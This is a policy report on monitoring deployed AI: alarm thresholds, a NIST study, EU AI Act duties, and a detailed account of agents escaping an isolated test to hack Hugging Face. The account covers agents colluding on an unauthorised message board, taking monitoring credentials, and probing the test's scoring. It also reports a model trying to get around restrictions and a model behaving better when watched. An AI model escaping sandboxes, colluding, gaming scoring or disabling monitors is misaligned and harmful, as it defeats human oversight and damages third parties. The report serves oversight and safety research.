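| Claim to have looked up an order when it hasn't | Every such claim, compared with the tool's log | 10 a day | Engineer on call | Return to the previous version |
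| Bad advice about returns | 500 random conversations a day, graded by a second model | 12 a day | Head of customer service | Restore last week's instructions |
| Customers asking for a human | All conversations | Twice the usual weekly rate | Head of customer service | Read 50 of the conversations that day |

Excessive refunds and contact with unapproved systems should never happen, so a single case is enough for an alarm. Bad advice needs a higher threshold because some of it will always occur. If it turned up in 1% of conversations during a trial, a sample of 500 will contain five cases on average, but the number will vary from day to day by chance:

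| Alarm set at | Daily chance of a false alarm | Daily chance of an alarm if the rate doubles | Daily chance of an alarm if it triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cases or more | 13% | 78% | 98% |
| 12 cases or more | 0.5% | 30% | 82% |

With the alarm set at eight cases, staff would get a false alarm almost every week and might learn to ignore them. At twelve, they would get about two false alarms a year, but the alarm would take more than three days on average to go off if the rate doubled. The shop could accept that delay for clumsy advice about returns, but probably not for advice that might injure someone.

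Developers need to prepare their response to an alarm as thoroughly as the alarm itself. If the engineer on call needs a manager's approval to switch off refunds, a problem detected at two in the morning may continue until nine. Developers also need to rehearse the rollback, since even OpenAI took about 24 hours to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o.

The plan should also state who outside the team will hear about a fault. The shop might promise to tell the model's developer the same day, since other businesses that use the model may have the same problem, and to tell affected customers within two days. The signals cover only faults that somebody expected, so staff should also read some random conversations every week without a checklist.

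### What practitioners say is missing

Few organisations have much experience with such plans. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected practitioners' difficulties for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part in three workshops in April and May 2025. The team also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted quotations from both sources by theme. It arrived at six categories of monitoring, shown here with examples for the shop:

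| Category | Question | What the shop could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of refunds that are correct |
| Operational | Is the service steady? | Reply times and failed lookups |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Whether customers understand the answers |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Attempts to talk it into false refunds |
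| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether it describes return rights correctly |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people overall? | Whether some groups get fewer refunds than others |

Workshop participants talked relatively more about human factors, while the papers paid more attention to security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may therefore be underexplored.

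Many of the gaps participants reported correspond to columns in the shop's plan. They said it was often unclear what to monitor, and they wanted baselines for normal performance and agreed thresholds for acting when a system deviates from it. One thought it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Without a response plan, an organisation may have good monitoring tools and still lose days deciding what to do.

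Measuring performance is also harder after release than in a test, because nobody has prepared the right answers. The shop may not learn that a refund was wrong until the accounts fail to balance. It could ask customers, but one participant pointed out that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

The necessary information is also often split between companies. The shop can see its refunds but not what its supplier changed in the model, and the supplier doesn't know about the refunds. Sharing full logs would help, but they contain customers' personal data, and the supplier may want to keep its methods secret.

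Some harm is spread too thinly to show up in incident reports. If the assistant underpaid 10,000 refunds by 50 cents each, customers would lose 5,000 euros in total. Perhaps none would complain, and only someone who added up the refunds would find the fault.

Participants also described weak incentives to monitor models and report incidents. Monitoring costs money, customers may not pay extra for it, and a company that reports an incident may mainly harm itself. A model that recognises it is being monitored may also behave better while the monitoring lasts, so evaluation awareness can remain a problem after release.

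These are the opinions of workshop participants, and Rao and colleagues didn't count how many organisations lack thresholds or a prepared response. The workshops also took place about a year before the first of the 2026 agent incidents. Still, the complaints are specific, and later events supported several of them. NIST's *New Report*, a March 2026 summary, still lists basic questions as unsettled, such as how often to monitor and how to combine automatic checks with human ones.

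### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies most of its monitoring duties to *high-risk* systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and some safety components of products. The shop's assistant probably isn't high-risk, but a tool that ranked the shop's job applicants probably would be.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text of Article 72, which applies to *providers*, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name. A provider must:

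- collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime
- use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements
- where relevant, study how the system interacts with other AI systems
- base the monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation.

The amount of monitoring can be proportionate to the risk. The hiring tool's provider might ask employers for figures on whom the tool rejected and how often a recruiter overruled it.

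The Act originally required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt a binding template and a list of required contents by 2 February 2026. The July 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Union explains in the preamble that binding uniform conditions should exist only where strictly necessary, and that providers need flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisations. It also calls the template voluntary there, though Article 72 doesn't use that word. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the monitoring requirements as revised, but the basic duty to write a plan and monitor the system has not changed.

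Article 72 doesn't mention thresholds, a responsible person or a prepared response. There is a good case for flexibility, since a hiring tool and a medical device need different signals, but without a binding list, a provider could write a long plan that omits the same things NIST's participants lacked. How much this matters will depend on the guidance and on how strictly authorities read the plans.

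The amendments also postponed the main high-risk rules:

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act in general |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The duty to monitor in Article 72 can have little practical effect before December 2027. Article 72 isn't in the postponed chapter, but that chapter contains both the rules that make a system high-risk and the requirements that the provider has to check it against. Systems already on the market by the relevant date don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. People will probably disagree about what counts as a significant change in a product whose model changes every few months.

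### When a company must report an incident

Article 73 covers *serious incidents*, which are malfunctions that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or probably did, and normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

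All these limits start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may learn of it late and still report on time. The definition also requires actual harm, so a company would probably not have to report an agent that tried and failed to break into a hospital's computers, although the attempt would be a valuable warning.

After a report, the provider must investigate and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. A sensible plan would therefore have staff save a copy of the faulty version and its logs before trying repairs.

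Makers of general-purpose models already have their own duties, which began to apply in August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It also reports that in November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents with the models that pose the greatest risks. By the summer of 2026, the Commission still hadn't published its final guidance on Article 73.

### What AI developers had promised

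AI developers also write their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that call for evaluation before deployment, during training and after deployment. These policies express only an intention to explore outside oversight.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the framework, the company's risk process covers models it has released externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI still bases its internal practices, some of which go beyond what the law requires, on a separate Preparedness Framework.

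A commitment is much easier to test if it includes a number or a date. OpenAI's promise in the GPT-5.6 system card to prioritise checks of its forecasts has neither, so nobody can tell when the company has broken it. Anthropic's promise to evaluate every change to Claude Code's system prompt is more precise, but only Anthropic's staff can see whether the company keeps it.

### Agents that reached outside systems

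In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and was running with reduced safeguards.

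Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They could also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's network, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

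The attack began on 11 July. Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it, but it did not yet know whose they were.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, unaware that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating a break-in on its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two break-ins were the same incident. OpenAI (2026) issued a public statement on 21 July.

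Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

| Incident in 2026 | Began | Developer recognised it | Public disclosure |
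|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models in three organisations' systems | April | By 30 July | 30 July |

OpenAI took nine days to recognise what its agents had done. Anthropic's disclosure came at least three months after the earliest test, though the company may have known for part of that time. Outsiders noticed the Hugging Face attack before the AI developer did, as with the faults in Claude Code.

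### Why OpenAI didn't notice sooner

OpenAI appears to have had a suitable detector that wasn't monitoring the agents in the Hugging Face incident. According to a heading in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. However, OpenAI made this claim when it already understood the attack, and the claim doesn't show how many false alarms staff would have had to sort through first.

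OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their largest training runs, which it considered the greatest risk. The company didn't monitor every test or training run in which a model could use tools.

A simpler alarm, triggered by a single message between agents, might also have helped. Agents in separate, isolated tests should exchange no messages, so the alarm would have had few false positives, and staff could have seen that something was wrong without understanding the 70,000 messages. But such a monitor has to be out of the agents' reach, and these agents had obtained credentials for a security tool.

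There is hardly any outside evidence on the delay itself. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs OpenAI saw weeks earlier and the week after the attack, when OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents. Their report is therefore informative about how the agents cooperated, but much less so about how well OpenAI was monitoring them.

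European law wouldn't have filled the gap, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A lawyer could argue that the test counted as real-world because the agents ended up in another company's servers, but OpenAI had meant to keep it isolated. Even without the exemption, an Article 72 monitoring plan would have covered only a high-risk product on the market.

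Another OpenAI model went through an internal trial with better results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on the day the company recognised the Hugging Face attack, describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model sometimes tried to get around restrictions, a behaviour the company's pre-release evaluations hadn't revealed. OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of individually harmless steps can have a harmful result.

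OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks with these safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The size of the improvement is uncertain because OpenAI published no detection rates and a replay doesn't always produce the same behaviour. But staff were watching the model and stopped it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI lacked that kind of oversight of agents it was testing specifically for hacking ability.

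### OpenAI's rules after the attack

OpenAI announced stricter monitoring on 18 August. Some of it was already in force, and some was still a plan:

| Commitment | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
| Monitor all use of the Astra model with tools | Required since OpenAI judged on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
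| Pause the activity if staff can't rule out a critical breach within 30 minutes | Expected of staff |
| Send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying | An aim |
| Extend the Preparedness Framework across training and deployment | Intended, with no date |
| Involve outside organisations | Intended, with no date |

The pause rule is the most useful of these because it makes pausing the default, so a team that is unsure can't carry on while it looks for an explanation. The rule also covers the anomaly that NIST's participants didn't know how to handle. OpenAI says the safety, security and research teams receive the most urgent alerts. It doesn't say who may restart the work or when an outside company would hear about a breach, although Hugging Face would have benefited most from early news.

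The 30-minute limits aren't directly comparable to the nine days in July. The limits run from when the monitoring system flags something, but most of the July delay came before OpenAI knew there was anything to investigate. The wider coverage should therefore matter more than the speed of the alerts.

The monitoring works in stages. Detectors that use little computation check the model's internal activity at every *token*, a word or piece of a word, and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. Suppose a group of agents produces a billion tokens a day and the detectors wrongly flag one in a million, or 1,000 a day. If the investigators dismiss 99% of these, staff receive ten, which they could just about examine at half an hour each. But each stage can also miss real cases. If each catches 90% of the dangerous activity that reaches it, staff see only 81% of the total.

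OpenAI hasn't published such rates for its own system. The investigators also depend partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's tests found less incriminating information in Astra's reasoning than in its predecessor's.

According to OpenAI, monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output. A competitor that skips monitoring could spend the money it saves on experiments, which is the kind of commercial pressure NIST's participants described.

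OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence about the models' behaviour. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) spoke for OpenAI in calling for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, and for state laws until Congress acts. Such requirements would have helped in July only if they had covered tests as well as released products.

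### Arguing for safety before a training run

A company could also be required to justify a risky training run or test before it begins. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A safety case could also cover training if the "context" is the company's own computers and whatever the agents might reach from there.

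A simple safety case for a training run could rest on three claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agents can't reach outside systems | Attempts to break out by a model at least as capable |
| If they do, staff will know within 30 minutes | A list of everything the monitor covers, and staged incidents to test it |
| Staff can stop the run immediately | A timed rehearsal |

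Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would probably have wrongly accepted the claim about outside systems. The claim about monitoring would have been more useful, because supporting it would have required someone to check whether the monitor covered this test, and they would have found that it didn't.

Several safeguards together can also provide less protection than their separate failure rates suggest. Suppose agents escape in 1% of runs and the monitor misses 10% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, an unnoticed escape occurs in 0.1% of runs. But if agents that escape can also disable the monitor, the figure is close to 1%. The stolen monitoring credentials make this a practical concern, so a good safety case has to include a search for weaknesses that could defeat both safeguards at once.

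A company that writes its own safety case has a reason to accept it, especially when an expensive run depends on it. OpenAI held back its largest run until it had better evidence, but OpenAI alone judged when the evidence was good enough. An outside reviewer would be a stronger check if the reviewer could see the monitoring records, choose which dates to examine and delay the run.
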